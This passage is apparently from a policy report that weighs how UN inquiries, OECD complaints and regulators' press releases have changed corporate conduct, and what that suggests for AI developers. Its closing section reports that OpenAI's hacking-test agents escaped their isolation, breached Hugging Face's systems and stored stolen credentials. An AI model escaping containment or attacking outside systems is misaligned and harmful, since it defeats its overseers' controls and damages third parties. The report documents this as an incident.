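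Most of the other improvements began before the mission reported. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) states that the share of hate speech Facebook acted on that it had found before users reported it rose from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018 and 63 percent in the third. So 39 of the 50 percentage points came before the mission's report, which was published more than halfway through the third quarter. The figures exclude hate speech that nobody found. Journalists remained useful after the report. When Facebook removed more army-linked pages in October, it thanked the *New York Times* for information that had helped its investigation.

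Facebook had also paid a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Local organisations had asked for an assessment, and BSR started work in May, three months before the mission reported. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on two visits to Myanmar, consultations with about 60 people, interviews with Facebook staff and company documents. BSR warned that the assessment was not an audit and that its conclusions depended on the information it received. But it concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed press reports that presented it as a confession.

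BSR recommended a separate human rights policy, which Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) adopted in March 2021, more than two years later. Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* credits the recommendations with shaping significant investments, but Warofka's reply to BSR shows that some of that work was already under way. Facebook also preserved data from the accounts it removed. In August 2020 it began giving some of this data to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, shortly after the mechanism's head publicly complained that it had not done so. Meanwhile, the company opposed The Gambia's request to an American court for similar material. The Gambia could use the UN mission's findings in its case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, but it could not have sued Facebook there.

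Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) called the company's measures "wholly inadequate" because they concentrated on removing posts and left the main problem alone, which was that the algorithms deciding what people saw favoured whatever provoked a reaction. Facebook had, for example, given users stickers with a peace message to put on hateful posts, but activists noticed that the algorithms counted the stickers as a sign of interest and showed the posts to more people. Unlike the UN mission, Amnesty had internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. Much of the research in them concerned Facebook worldwide, so it is better evidence of how the algorithms spread hatred than of how much violence they caused in Myanmar.

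Rohingya refugees also asked Meta for $1 million to pay for education in the camps. The company refused, although the sum equalled 33 minutes of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion. Meta may have worried more about appearing to admit liability than about the money.

Attempts to get courts and regulators to act have so far had little success. In April 2026, a US appeals court ruled that the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, barred a lawsuit by two Rohingya women against Meta (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence*, 2026). The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026). Amnesty International (2025) joined a whistleblower and other groups in asking the US securities regulator to investigate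 whether Meta had misled investors about its conduct in Myanmar.

Facebook's improvements may not last. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, but over a third were still online after a month, despite the group's reports and appeals to Facebook. The sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar, and no comparable test from 2018 exists. The group also points out that Meta's own worldwide figures show much less proactive moderation since it relaxed its rules in January 2025. The country-specific figures that the UN mission wanted, some of which Facebook published in 2018, were no longer available.

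### Angola's diamonds and De Beers

De Beers changed its policy on Angolan diamonds five months before UN investigators reported on the trade in them. In the 1990s the Angolan rebel movement UNITA paid for its war largely with diamonds. The campaign group Global Witness estimated that UNITA earned $3.7 billion from them between 1992 and 1998. In June 1998 the UN Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate. That December Global Witness published *A Rough Trade*, which used De Beers' annual reports to show that the company had been buying Angolan diamonds on the open market. De Beers, which then sold about two-thirds of the world's rough diamonds, denied breaking the embargo.

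The Council set up a panel of experts in May 1999 to find out who was helping UNITA evade the sanctions. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's sanctions committee on Angola, held talks with De Beers that year. In early October European activists launched Fatal Transactions, a campaign to tell consumers about diamonds and war. Within days De Beers announced that it would stop buying Angolan diamonds, except for some it had contracted to buy from official sources. Early in 2000 it promised to guarantee that the stones it sold did not come from rebels.

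The panel's report, published in March 2000, accused the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping UNITA and criticised the lax controls in Antwerp, the main diamond market. Naming two serving heads of state broke with the UN's usual caution. De Beers had already made its two main promises by then, so the findings cannot have caused them.

The inquiry may still have influenced De Beers while it was going on, since the company knew that investigators were tracing the trade. But De Beers had other reasons to act. The campaign threatened demand for engagement rings, and an embargo was already in force. The company was also changing its strategy. For decades it had bought up surplus diamonds to support the price, which left it with a stockpile worth billions of dollars. In July 2000 it announced that it would stop doing this and concentrate on promoting its own diamonds. Promising that these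 were conflict-free suited the new strategy and gave De Beers an advantage over traders who could not promise the same.

The panel probably had more effect on governments and the rest of the industry. In May 2000 southern African governments met companies and campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa, to discuss how to trace rough diamonds. The industry formed the World Diamond Council in July, and the UN General Assembly backed creating a certification scheme in December. The resulting Kimberley Process took effect in January 2003. Participating governments certify their exports of rough diamonds and ban trade in them with countries outside the scheme. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of Congo, which could not explain where its diamond exports came from.

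The Kimberley Process went further than De Beers' voluntary promise, which had covered one company, by threatening exporting countries with the loss of their market. But the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so it does not cover abuses by governments. Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left in 2011, partly because of this gap.

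### The Congo panel's list

Another UN panel named far more companies and had a harder time defending its choices. It investigated how armies, rebels and businesses were profiting from minerals during the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 it recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies and 54 people, and travel bans on those people. It also listed 85 companies, including Anglo American, Barclays and De Beers, that it considered in breach of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The guidelines are recommendations on responsible conduct that governments, mostly of rich countries, address to companies.

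The third list gave the companies' names but not what each had done. Many companies complained that the panel had not heard them before naming them, and some said they did not know what they were accused of. The panel had also included South African companies, although South Africa had not signed up to the Guidelines. These objections were serious because a bank with a client in the Congo appeared on the same list as a company that traded with armed groups. The panel replied that the companies had contributed, directly or indirectly, to a trade that kept the war going.

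In January 2003 the Security Council told the panel to let companies respond and to publish their replies. In its final report that October, the panel marked the cases of about 40 companies as resolved, roughly half the number on the third list. Some had ended the business in question or promised to change how they worked, while others had given explanations that satisfied the panel. The panel insisted that resolving a case did not mean its original finding had been wrong.

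The panel classed a case as resolved whether the company had stopped buying minerals from a rebel area or had shown that it never bought any. Only the first company had changed its conduct, so counting every resolved case as a success would overstate the panel's influence. Rights and Accountability in Development (RAID), a British group, criticised the panel for closing cases without explaining publicly how it had resolved them.

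Legislation later brought more systematic changes. In 2010 the US Congress required publicly traded companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Congo or its neighbours. Manufacturers the panel had never named then started asking their suppliers for evidence. UN investigators and campaigners had been documenting the trade for about ten years before the law passed, which probably helped to get it through Congress.

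### OECD National Contact Points

The Congo panel passed some unresolved cases to National Contact Points, offices that every government adhering to the OECD Guidelines must set up. About 50 governments now have one. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain to a contact point that a company has not followed the Guidelines. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination and, if so, offers mediation, which the company can refuse. At the end, the office publishes a statement. Some contact points, including Britain's, may state whether the company broke the Guidelines, but the American one does not.

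Contact points cannot impose penalties or compel evidence. In the Congo cases, the UN panel kept much of its evidence confidential, and several contact points said they could not take the cases further without it. After a complaint by RAID, the British contact point concluded in 2008 that the cargo airline DAS Air, which had already gone out of business, had broken the Guidelines by its flights during the war.

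The success rate depends heavily on which complaints one counts. In a 2016 review, the OECD reported that about half the complaints accepted for further examination between 2011 and 2015 had ended in an agreement, and about 36 percent had led the company to change its internal policies. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints that communities and campaigners had filed since 2000. In *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), it found that 14 percent had brought some kind of remedy and only 1 percent had directly improved conditions for the victims.

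Both figures can be right. Suppose people file 100 complaints and contact points accept 60. If 36 percent of the accepted complaints lead to a new policy, that is about 22 percent of all complaints. Many of the new policies may commit a company to better checks in future without helping the people who complained.

One of the best-known agreements concerned Virunga National Park, a World Heritage Site in the Congo. The British company SOCO International had a licence to look for oil in an area that included part of the park. In October 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the British contact point, which accepted part of the complaint and arranged mediation. In June 2014 SOCO and WWF published a joint statement in which SOCO said it would finish a seismic survey it had already begun, but would not drill in Virunga unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was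 compatible with the park's World Heritage status. SOCO also promised to stay out of other World Heritage Sites, and WWF withdrew its complaint.

SOCO faced other pressures besides the complaint. The British government had publicly opposed oil exploration in Virunga since 2012, investors were asking questions, and a documentary about the park premiered two months before the agreement. SOCO also had not yet shown that the prospect it was giving up was worth drilling. The contact point's main contribution was probably a private negotiation that turned these pressures into a written promise. Some campaigners disliked the condition about UNESCO because they feared that the Congo might redraw the park's boundaries. SOCO no longer held the licence by the end of 2015.

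A government can also impose consequences on companies that refuse to take part in the complaint process in good faith. Canada withdraws diplomatic support abroad from such companies, as it did with China Gold International Resources in 2015. The 2023 revision of the Guidelines covers how companies develop and sell technology, so someone harmed by an AI agent could file a complaint against an American developer. The American contact point could offer mediation, but it could not make the developer attend or hand over its logs.

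### The database of companies linked to Israeli settlements

In March 2016 the Human Rights Council asked the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for a database of businesses involved in any of ten activities connected with Israeli settlements in occupied territory, including supplying construction equipment, providing services that support the settlements and using their natural resources. The Council wanted the database within a year, but OHCHR took almost four. In February 2020 it published a list of 112 companies, 94 based in Israel and 18 in other countries. The list included Airbnb, Booking.com, Expedia and TripAdvisor.

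Israel called the database a blacklist that served the campaign to boycott the country, and the United States also condemned it. Critics point out that the Council has not ordered a similar database for any other occupied territory, so companies doing similar business elsewhere escape attention. OHCHR replied that it was carrying out the Council's instructions and that the database was not a judicial finding. It had contacted the companies before publishing their names. The complaint about unequal treatment is a fair criticism of the Council, but it does not show that any particular entry is wrong.

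In June 2023 OHCHR removed 15 companies that no longer met its criteria, leaving 97. In September 2025 it removed seven more and added 68, for a total of 158. In about five and a half years, 22 companies left the list, but it is unclear how many stopped meeting the criteria because they had been listed. For example, the American food company General Mills announced in 2022 that it was selling its share of a joint venture with a factory in a settlement industrial zone. Campaigners who had organised a boycott claimed a victory, while General Mills presented the sale as part of its business strategy.

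In November 2018, before the UN published its database, Airbnb announced that it would remove about 200 listings in settlements. Human Rights Watch released a report on holiday rentals there the next day. Israeli hosts and property owners sued in the United States, and several American states threatened to stop investing in the company. In April 2019 Airbnb settled the lawsuits and kept the listings, promising to give its profits from them to humanitarian organisations. The UN included Airbnb in its database ten months later, and the company did not change its policy again. Removing 200 of several million listings had seemed likely to cost the company little until it faced the lawsuits and the states' threats.

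Some investors used the UN database. In 2021 the Norwegian pension company KLP sold its holdings in 16 companies that it linked to settlements, including Motorola Solutions. Most of the 16 were in the database. The database saved investors some research, but those who did not share KLP's ethical rules had little reason to sell.

### The 2025 report on technology companies

A UN special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on a country or subject. Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer, has been the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories since 2022. In a report published at the end of June 2025, she accused more than 40 companies of supporting Israel's occupation and profiting from genocide in Gaza. She named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon for supplying cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. She called on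 companies to stop any business linked to violations and on courts to investigate executives.

On 9 July the United States imposed sanctions on her, which froze any assets she had there and barred Americans from doing business with her. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused her of antisemitism and of waging economic warfare, but she denied both accusations. Rubio objected to her support for the International Criminal Court's case against Israeli leaders and to letters she had sent to American companies, which she had no power as a rapporteur to punish.

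Albanese's critics also objected to the report itself, noting that she had no access to the companies' records and had grouped weapons manufacturers with companies that sold general-purpose products such as cloud storage. They argued that selling a service to a government does not make a company responsible for everything the government does with it. They also thought she had treated genocide as established when no international court had ruled on it. Her defenders answered that she had sent companies the allegations beforehand, and that the International Court of Justice had already found Israel's occupation unlawful in a 2024 advisory opinion. That opinion supports her on the occupation but does not show what any particular cloud service was used for.

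Microsoft changed its conduct in 2025, apparently because of journalists rather than an international inquiry. In May, after months of employee protests, it announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that Israel had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

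Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the *Guardian*, explaining that its journalists had information from outside the company that Microsoft could not obtain itself because it did not read its customers' data. Their report described one customer and one use, which Microsoft could compare with its billing records and its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Albanese had asked for a much broader withdrawal, but Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts. Her report may have added to the pressure, but Microsoft's announcement followed the journalists' findings closely.

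In the months after Albanese's report, Google and Amazon announced no comparable restriction on Project Nimbus, their joint cloud contract with the Israeli government. The *Washington Post* reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin called the UN "transparently antisemitic" in an internal discussion of the report. Company leaders can evidently respond to criticism by rejecting the critic, much as governments do.

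Large investors also hesitated. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which its sovereign wealth fund sells shares in companies. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which made up much of its portfolio. A fund can easily sell its shares in a small manufacturer, but selling the largest technology companies would change its overall returns.

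### What the companies that changed had in common

The table compares the companies whose decisions are easiest to date.

| Company | Decision | Timing | Cost to the company | Position of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Banned Myanmar's generals | Hours after the UN report | Low | Some pressure from the US Congress over hate speech |
| De Beers | Stopped most buying of Angolan diamonds | 5 months before the UN report, during the inquiry | Low, given its new strategy | Security Council embargo |
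| SOCO | Agreed not to drill in Virunga | 8 months after a complaint to a contact point | Uncertain, since it had not proved that the oil was worth drilling | Britain opposed drilling |
| Airbnb | Removed settlement listings, then kept them | Both before the UN list | Low at first, then high | US states opposed removal |
| Microsoft | Cut off some services to one military unit | 12 weeks after the UN report, 7 weeks after the press report | Low | US sanctions on the rapporteur |

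The most consistent pattern is that companies made changes that cost them little. These companies gave up a small part of their business, and Airbnb reversed its decision when the cost rose. Facebook banned generals and hired reviewers but, according to Amnesty, kept the algorithms on which its advertising income depended. Downs and colleagues' work on treaties would predict this. The refused request for $1 million shows that agreeing to a request can cost more than the sum itself, because a small payment may encourage larger claims.

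Selling to consumers made companies easier to influence, especially De Beers, which marketed diamonds as symbols of romance. But Airbnb reversed its decision even though it sold to consumers, and SOCO gave in even though it sold nothing directly to the public. Specific findings also made it easier for companies to act. Facebook could look up a general's account and Microsoft could check a customer's records, whereas many companies on the Congo list did not know what they were supposed to correct.

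Government support mattered most when it gave companies a reason to keep a promise, as the Kimberley Process did. Where American authorities opposed the finding, the companies made narrower changes or reversed them. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of government support from that of cost, and these cases are well known partly because the inquiries were followed by some change. Statistical studies of many companies can better estimate the average effect of public exposure.

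These cases suggest that an AI developer would respond faster to a finding about one badly configured test than to general criticism of how it develops its models, because it could fix the test without delaying a product. Investigators would also need to explain the evidence against each company they named, or the debate would shift to their methods, as it did with the Congo panel's list. The US sanctions on Albanese add a risk that the Congo panel did not face. Most leading developers are American, so an investigator who names them might need protection from the US government, whose regulators would be best placed to act on the findings.

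## Statistical studies and experiments on public exposure

To estimate the usual effect of public exposure, researchers have to include cases in which it changed nothing. They have done so for the governments of more than a hundred countries and for thousands of American workplaces. The best of these studies found a large effect on companies, but the publicity came from a regulator that could also fine the companies. The studies of governments had conflicting results, and several found only small or short-lived effects.

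### Why a simple comparison misleads

Like the UN when it decides where to send an inquiry, critics tend to pick governments with bad records, which can make criticism look harmful even when it helps. Statisticians divide the difference between the criticised governments and the rest into two parts:

observed gap = effect of exposure + gap that would have existed anyway

Comparing each country with its own past removes much, but not all, of the gap that would have existed anyway. Critics may respond to early signs of a crisis, when abuses would have risen the following year anyway, or to an unusually bad year, after which abuses would probably have fallen without the criticism. Researchers can do better if they find an arbitrary rule that exposed one party and spared a nearly identical one. Such rules are rare in world politics, so most studies of governments have to rely on statistical controls.

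### Governments after criticism

In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty's press releases and reports, human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She checked whether criticism in one year was followed by more or fewer abuses in the next, after allowing for earlier abuses, democracy, wealth, population and war.

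Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, though this result was not statistically significant in her main estimates. Killing, torture and disappearances rarely stopped and sometimes increased. The increases were small. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047, so a country criticised by all three sources would score about 0.14 higher than one criticised by none. UN resolutions alone were not followed by a significant change in either direction. That is her closest result to the case of a UN fact-finding body, although a resolution is a vote by governments and may contain no new facts.

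Hafner-Burton's data also show how selective critics are. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United States and Britain. She tried to correct for this selectivity using factors that help predict which countries are criticised, such as the size of their armed forces and how often they missed votes in the UN General Assembly. These factors predicted criticism too weakly to settle the result on terror, which she advised treating with particular caution.

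Criticism may not have provoked the extra violence. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders can change an election law more easily than they can control police officers and prison guards, while others may use violence to offset reforms they made under pressure. The first group would need help and the second a stronger penalty. Chayes and Chayes and their critics disagreed over the same two remedies in their debate about treaties.

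Studies of the worst atrocities are more encouraging. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) examined genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism by Amnesty, by the media of rich countries and by the UN Commission was in each case associated with less severe killing. This result may differ from Hafner-Burton's partly because the sample included only extreme killing, which has more room to fall than to rise. A later study, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found that criticism helped only in politicides. For a hypothetical politicide, the estimated chance of the killing becoming less severe rose from 63 percent to 66.5 percent with a single Amnesty report.

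Studying single events instead of whole years shows timing more clearly. Franklin (2008), in *Shame on You*, analysed 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after human rights criticism. According to PoliSciData's *Criticism Didn't Last*, the improvement occurred where governments had relatively strong economic ties with other countries, and it lasted less than six months. Campaign groups, churches and foreign governments had more influence than intergovernmental organisations such as the UN.

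Criticism seems to need support from others to change conduct. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* used Reuters news reports to record what human rights groups demanded and of whom. It found that criticism improved governments' conduct only when local human rights groups were active in the country or when other governments and organisations joined in, much as Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model would predict. Yearly data may be too coarse to establish why, as *Human rights "naming & shaming" and civil war violence* (2012) concluded about civil wars. *Naming and shaming*, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's review of research on mass atrocities, found mixed results and little evidence about what makes criticism effective.

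UN commissions of inquiry are even harder to study statistically, because there have been few of them and the countries involved have little in common. Their most important effects may also take too long to appear in the data. A study that measured killings in Myanmar one or even five years after the UN mission's 2018 report would have recorded a failure and missed the court judgment of 2026. But that judgment has not yet changed much for the Rohingya, so a statistician could reasonably argue that the measure was right.

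### Whether anyone else imposes a cost

Aid is one of the few areas where researchers can directly measure whether others act on a public finding. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) asked whether governments that violate human rights lose aid. They reasoned that donor governments often have their own reasons to keep giving, such as an alliance or a trade deal, while the World Bank and similar lenders might have fewer. After the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned a country, these international lenders committed less money to it, but total aid from individual governments did not fall.

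Dietrich and Murdie (2017), in *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery*, found that from 2004 to 2010, donor governments sent more of their aid to a country through channels that bypassed its government after campaign groups criticised that country. Smaller donors did this, but major powers did not. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) found a similar shift after criticism in the Human Rights Council, especially when the media covered the criticism, but no cut in aid to the governments themselves.

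An AI developer's home government is in much the same position as a major donor because it has a stake in the company's success. An insurer is more like the World Bank. It can refuse cover without upsetting an ally, so it may be more willing to act on a critical finding.

Governments also care about what their voters think of foreign criticism. Survey experiments can measure this without the selection problem, because researchers randomly choose who reads the criticism. Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure because it has no penalties. Reading that other countries had criticised the United States made people more supportive of keeping to the agreement. The criticism had the most effect when the country had partly complied, and the government could weaken that effect by defending itself. Democrats responded more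 than Republicans.

Criticism from allies did not work significantly better than criticism from other countries in this experiment, which counts against Terman's view that the relationship is decisive. Evidence from China supports her theory more. Gruffydd-Jones (2019) found that American pressure could make Chinese citizens more satisfied with their country's human rights record. The results may not conflict, because the topics are so different. An American who reads about emissions targets has less reason to feel insulted than a Chinese citizen who reads that a rival thinks the country abuses its people. These experiments record what people say in a survey minutes after reading a short text, so they cannot show whether a government would have changed its policy.

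### Press releases about workplace safety

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the kind of arbitrary rule that studies of governments lack. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters set a common rule that regional offices should issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The release named the company and described its violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications.

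A company with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but under the rule only the first would appear in a press release. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so companies could not try to stay below it. Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines on either side of the threshold, and companies just above and just below it looked alike before the press releases. Both findings suggest that inspectors were not raising fines to embarrass companies they disliked.

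His main question was how other companies reacted. He looked at later OSHA inspections of workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the fined company. Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. Workplaces near a company just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations than workplaces near a company just below it. But OSHA's offices often ignored the rule, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release is therefore larger:

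0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

The workplaces near companies below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release cut violations by about 73 percent.

The effect weakened with distance, to about 36 percent within 10 kilometres and about 30 percent within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). It was still visible three years later. Workplaces in other industries did not change, even next door. Both the most dangerous violations and the minor ones fell. OSHA also opened 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations near companies just above the threshold, though such accidents are rare and the estimate is less certain.

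Johnson tested whether something else could explain the results. When he repeated the analysis with false thresholds, he found no effect. Before 2009, two OSHA regions used a $40,000 threshold, and fines above that amount led to fewer violations nearby only in those regions.

Johnson calculated in the published version that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. Two other figures roughly account for this number. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* reports that after a press release there are about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres. Johnson's 2022 slides put the improvement at those workplaces at 75 percent of what inspecting each one would have achieved. Multiplying the two gives a little over 230. The 2017 draft gave a lower figure, "at least 40", because it counted only workplaces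 within five kilometres.

The 210 figure is an average for serious violators near the threshold. It also depends on an estimate of how much inspections improve safety, which Johnson took from earlier research. If inspections improve safety more than that research found, one press release is equivalent to fewer than 210 of them.

Johnson found that press releases improved safety in areas with strong labour unions, but found no improvement where unions were weak. He concluded that employers feared their workers' reaction, since workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers may also react to publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy cites a flavourings manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. The American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers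 could make such publicity less effective.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that the press releases also worked by prompting employees to report unsafe workplaces. They studied 554 releases issued between 2003 and 2023, using records of every tip about unsafe workplaces that OSHA received, more than a million in all. After a press release, tips about the same industry in the same county rose by about 15 percent. The 554 releases brought in roughly 400 extra tips, which led to 172 extra inspections and $1.89 million in fines. Workplace injuries also fell.

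Tips increased mainly when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme and a news outlet covered the story, and the increase disappeared after about six months. An international body could collect tips in the same way, and employees of AI developers may know of incidents that no outsider has noticed. But OSHA could send an inspector to check a tip, whereas an international body would have to ask the company or find a regulator willing to investigate.

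### Whether the result holds without the power to fine

OSHA could enter the workplaces it wrote about and fine their owners, and every neighbouring company knew that the same could happen to it. A body without these powers cannot expect the same result.

Johnson's method removes part of this problem. The companies on both sides of the threshold had paid almost the same fine, so the fine cannot explain why their neighbours behaved differently. But a press release might have frightened the neighbours by reminding them that OSHA fines companies, in which case the publicity would work only because OSHA could impose penalties.

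Johnson offers two pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, managers reduced other violations at least as much as the ones described in the press release. If they had been trying to avoid fines, they should have concentrated on the ones described, since OSHA was evidently looking for those. Second, companies named in press releases improved more than companies with nearly identical fines and no press release, though both groups already knew that OSHA was willing to fine them. The second result comes from a small sample, and Johnson treats it as suggestive.

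The role of unions also suggests that publicity can affect employers apart from any fine, because a union can use information about a dangerous workplace whether or not anyone has fined the owner. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine. OSHA's fines were low by law and repeat inspections were unlikely, so companies had little to fear from either.

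Johnson's draft cites contrary evidence from pollution control. A 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward found that when the US Environmental Protection Agency fined one plant, others in the same state committed fewer violations. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on the other plants. These inspections came without OSHA's kind of publicity, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but the result is a reason not to assume that fines are unimportant.

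Legal access also makes findings more believable. A newspaper could print OSHA's account of a missing guardrail without checking it because an inspector had been in the building. An international body that had worked from a developer's own summary could not offer the same assurance. In the earlier model, Johnson's study is good evidence that reputational loss (R) can be large when the chances of finding the facts (q) and being believed (a) are both high. It does not estimate what happens when they are low, and it cannot fully separate R from the fear of a penalty.

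### Share prices and transparency scores

Researchers also use share prices to measure what exposure costs a company. In an event study, they compare the company's share price after some news with the price they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. If the market rises by 1 percent and a company that normally moves with it falls by 2 percent, they attribute a 3 percent fall to the news.

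*The Value of Names* (Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky, 2020) applied this method to mining companies that news reports had linked to the killing of activists. The median company lost more than $100 million in market value over ten days. The losses were larger when no other major story was in the news. If investors had been worried only about trouble at the mine, other headlines should have made little difference, so the publicity itself probably cost the companies money.

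It's unclear how much a loss of that size would worry an AI developer. For a company worth $1 trillion, $100 million is 0.01 percent, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day. A developer without publicly traded shares has no daily share price. A fall in the share price also doesn't prove that a company changed its conduct. Shares could fall because investors expect customers to leave, or because they expect the company to spend money on fixing the problem.

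For AI developers, the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Much of the early rise came from previously unpublished information that developers supplied during the second round of scoring.

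The scores cannot show that public criticism caused the rise or that companies lost interest afterwards. The researchers scored the leading developers at the same time, so there was no comparable group of unscored companies. They also changed the set of companies between editions and rewrote the questions for 2025. A developer can also publish more about its tests without making its models any safer.

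### Why frontier developers may respond differently

Johnson had thousands of workplaces to compare, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Suppose an inquiry names four of eight developers, and three of the named developers (75 percent) then change how they test agents, compared with one of the other four (25 percent). If four of the eight were going to change anyway, at least three of them would fall in the named group by chance 17 times out of 70, or about 24 percent of the time. Even a large effect could therefore easily be indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small.

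The unnamed companies are also a poor comparison, because they read the same report. Johnson's largest and best-established effect was on companies that OSHA had not named. If an inquiry into OpenAI led Google and Anthropic to improve their tests as much as OpenAI did, comparing OpenAI with the other two would wrongly show that the inquiry had no effect. The histories of Facebook, De Beers and the others have a similar weakness, since they mostly follow the criticized companies and can miss changes among competitors.

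The workplace results are also more encouraging than those histories about the kinds of changes companies make. Companies that UN inquiries named mostly gave up things that cost them little, whereas neighbours of the companies OSHA named corrected dangerous faults as well as trivial ones. But installing a guardrail is cheap compared with delaying an AI model for several months, and Johnson's study does not show how companies respond when safety costs them a large part of their income.

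Fast growth makes lost customers easier to bear. A company whose sales would have doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion can lose a tenth of that $20 billion to bad publicity and still grow by 80 percent. Its managers may barely notice the loss, or may accept it to release a model before a competitor does.

Most of a developer's large customers are businesses, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of exposure. A business can have specialists read a technical report, and it has its own reputation and data to protect, so it may react to details that ordinary users would ignore. Starbucks left its supplier within a week, but it could presumably buy flavourings elsewhere. A company that has built its software around one developer's model may need months to switch.

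Like the unionised workers in Johnson's study, employees of AI developers can make demands of their employer, even without a union, because their skills are scarce. But workers at a dangerous factory are trying to avoid being injured themselves, while an escaped AI agent usually harms other organisations. Employees who own shares in the developer also have a reason to keep quiet, because they lose money if a scandal lowers the share price.

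The largest difference may be government support. A frontier developer accused by an international body could ask a friendly government to dismiss the finding, whereas OSHA's targets could not, because the finding came from their own government. Johnson's 73 percent figure is probably better evidence of what a home regulator could achieve by publicising an international finding as its own than of what the international body could achieve alone.

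## Who investigated the 2026 AI agent breaches and what they could see

The workplace inspectors in Johnson's study could enter the factories they wrote about. According to Common Dreams, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI pointed out after the Hugging Face breach that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do the same at a frontier developer. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 breaches therefore comes from the developers, the victims, three researchers OpenAI invited in, and outsiders who found traces on the open internet.

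### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not plan to release. Staff gave agents running on these models tasks from ExploitGym, a set of problems about exploiting software flaws, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many got past both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data, including four code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

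Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert on 19 July about other suspicious activity led OpenAI's security staff to the ExploitGym tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this discovery his favourite detail.

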